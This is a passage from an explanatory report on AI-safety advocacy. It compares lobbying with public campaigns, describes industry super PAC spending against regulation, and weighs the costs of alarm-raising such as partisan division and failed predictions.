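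Some groups combine the two approaches. ControlAI built the tool that let viewers email their representatives, and it also briefs legislators in person. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The group can record whom it met and who signed afterwards, so this result is easier to trace than a change in public opinion. But legislators who accept a meeting may already be sympathetic, and signing commits them to little. ControlAI could better measure the effect of its briefings by approaching legislators in random order and comparing those it has approached with those still waiting.

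Working through professional groups is a middle course between persuading the public and lobbying government. A medical association or trade union already has members who trust it and officials who talk to ministers, so persuading a few dozen people there could reach both members and ministers. The argument is good, but nobody appears to have measured the results of such work on AI.

The choice also depends on what a campaign wants. A technical standard for reporting incidents needs a few officials who understand it, and publicity could attract opponents. A worldwide halt would impose enormous costs on powerful companies, and governments seem unlikely to agree to one without strong public demand. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined allies in Parliament with growing popular support. Ending the trade took 20 years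 and abolishing slavery took about three decades more, which is far longer than many AI campaigners think they have.

### The industry's own campaigns

Campaigners also face opponents who respond to their messages. One such network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

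Some of this money was meant to influence politicians whether or not it persuaded voters. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the network had tried to intimidate legislators into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". A legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores may drop a bill even if the advertisements changed no voters' minds. This effect would be very hard to detect, because nobody records the bills that politicians decide not to introduce.

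The deterrent may have weakened during 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. The two largest networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to HR News. One of the two was Public First, so the retreat was not limited to opponents of regulation. Brockman also backed out of a planned further $25 million donation in September.

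No one appears to have published an independent test of the industry's own advertisements, but researchers have tested similar messages. The message about innovation and growth in Diffusion's dial test soon lost its early appeal. However, the optimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested made people slightly less willing to sign a petition. That effect may matter more to the industry than popularity, because a company that wants to avoid new rules only needs people not to campaign for them.

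A better test would assign people to see a warning, an industry advertisement, both or neither, and then offer everyone a real petition. The group that saw both would matter most, because voters are likely to see both during a campaign. The advertisement would also need to be current. Leading the Future said in September that it supported policies to "protect workers, families, and communities", and an opponent that has adopted some of the campaigners' language may be harder to answer than one that talks only about growth.

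### What raising alarm can cost

Partisan division is the harm with the clearest warning signs. Concern about AI ending humanity rose among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly moved among conservatives. Miller and colleagues reported that after the midterms, leading Democrats promised to use their new majority against technology companies, and Senator Ed Markey spoke of issuing a vast number of subpoenas. PauseAI US has said that the movement must avoid becoming partisan, as climate change did in the United States. The figures on concern do not show that warnings of extinction drove liberals and conservatives apart. Trump's opposition to a ban, the industry's donations to Republicans and the Democrats' choice of campaign themes could also have done so.

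The best evidence of a backlash comes from a study of American protests in the 1960s, described by Dickens, which again used rainfall and found that violent protests reduced support for the protesters' side. Peaceful disruption seems less risky. Social Change Lab polled the British public around the time of disruptive climate protests and found no fall in support for climate action, though a critic argued that respondents might have given socially acceptable answers. Rogers credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups, even though the public disliked its tactics.

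Warnings may also increase support for measures campaigners did not ask for. Battiston and colleagues tested a warning about jobs that slightly raised support for redistribution as well as regulation, though their optimistic statement did too. In the midterms, candidates turned worry about AI into opposition to data centres. Blocking a data centre in Ohio might slow AI development a little, or the company might build it in another country with weaker rules. A frightened government could also decide to race faster, believing that its rivals would be less careful.

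There is least evidence about whether failed predictions damage credibility. Coxon's warning mentioned the end of the decade, and if 2030 passes without disaster, opponents will quote it. People might then dismiss later warnings, including better ones, or they might forget the date or accept that a danger can be real even if it comes later than predicted. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, only the most distant forecast clearly raised worry, which is a reason to be careful with near dates, but the experiment did not follow participants long enough to see a forecast fail. Researchers could test the effect on credibility now by showing one group past predictions about AI that proved wrong and another group past predictions that proved right, then giving both groups the same new warning.
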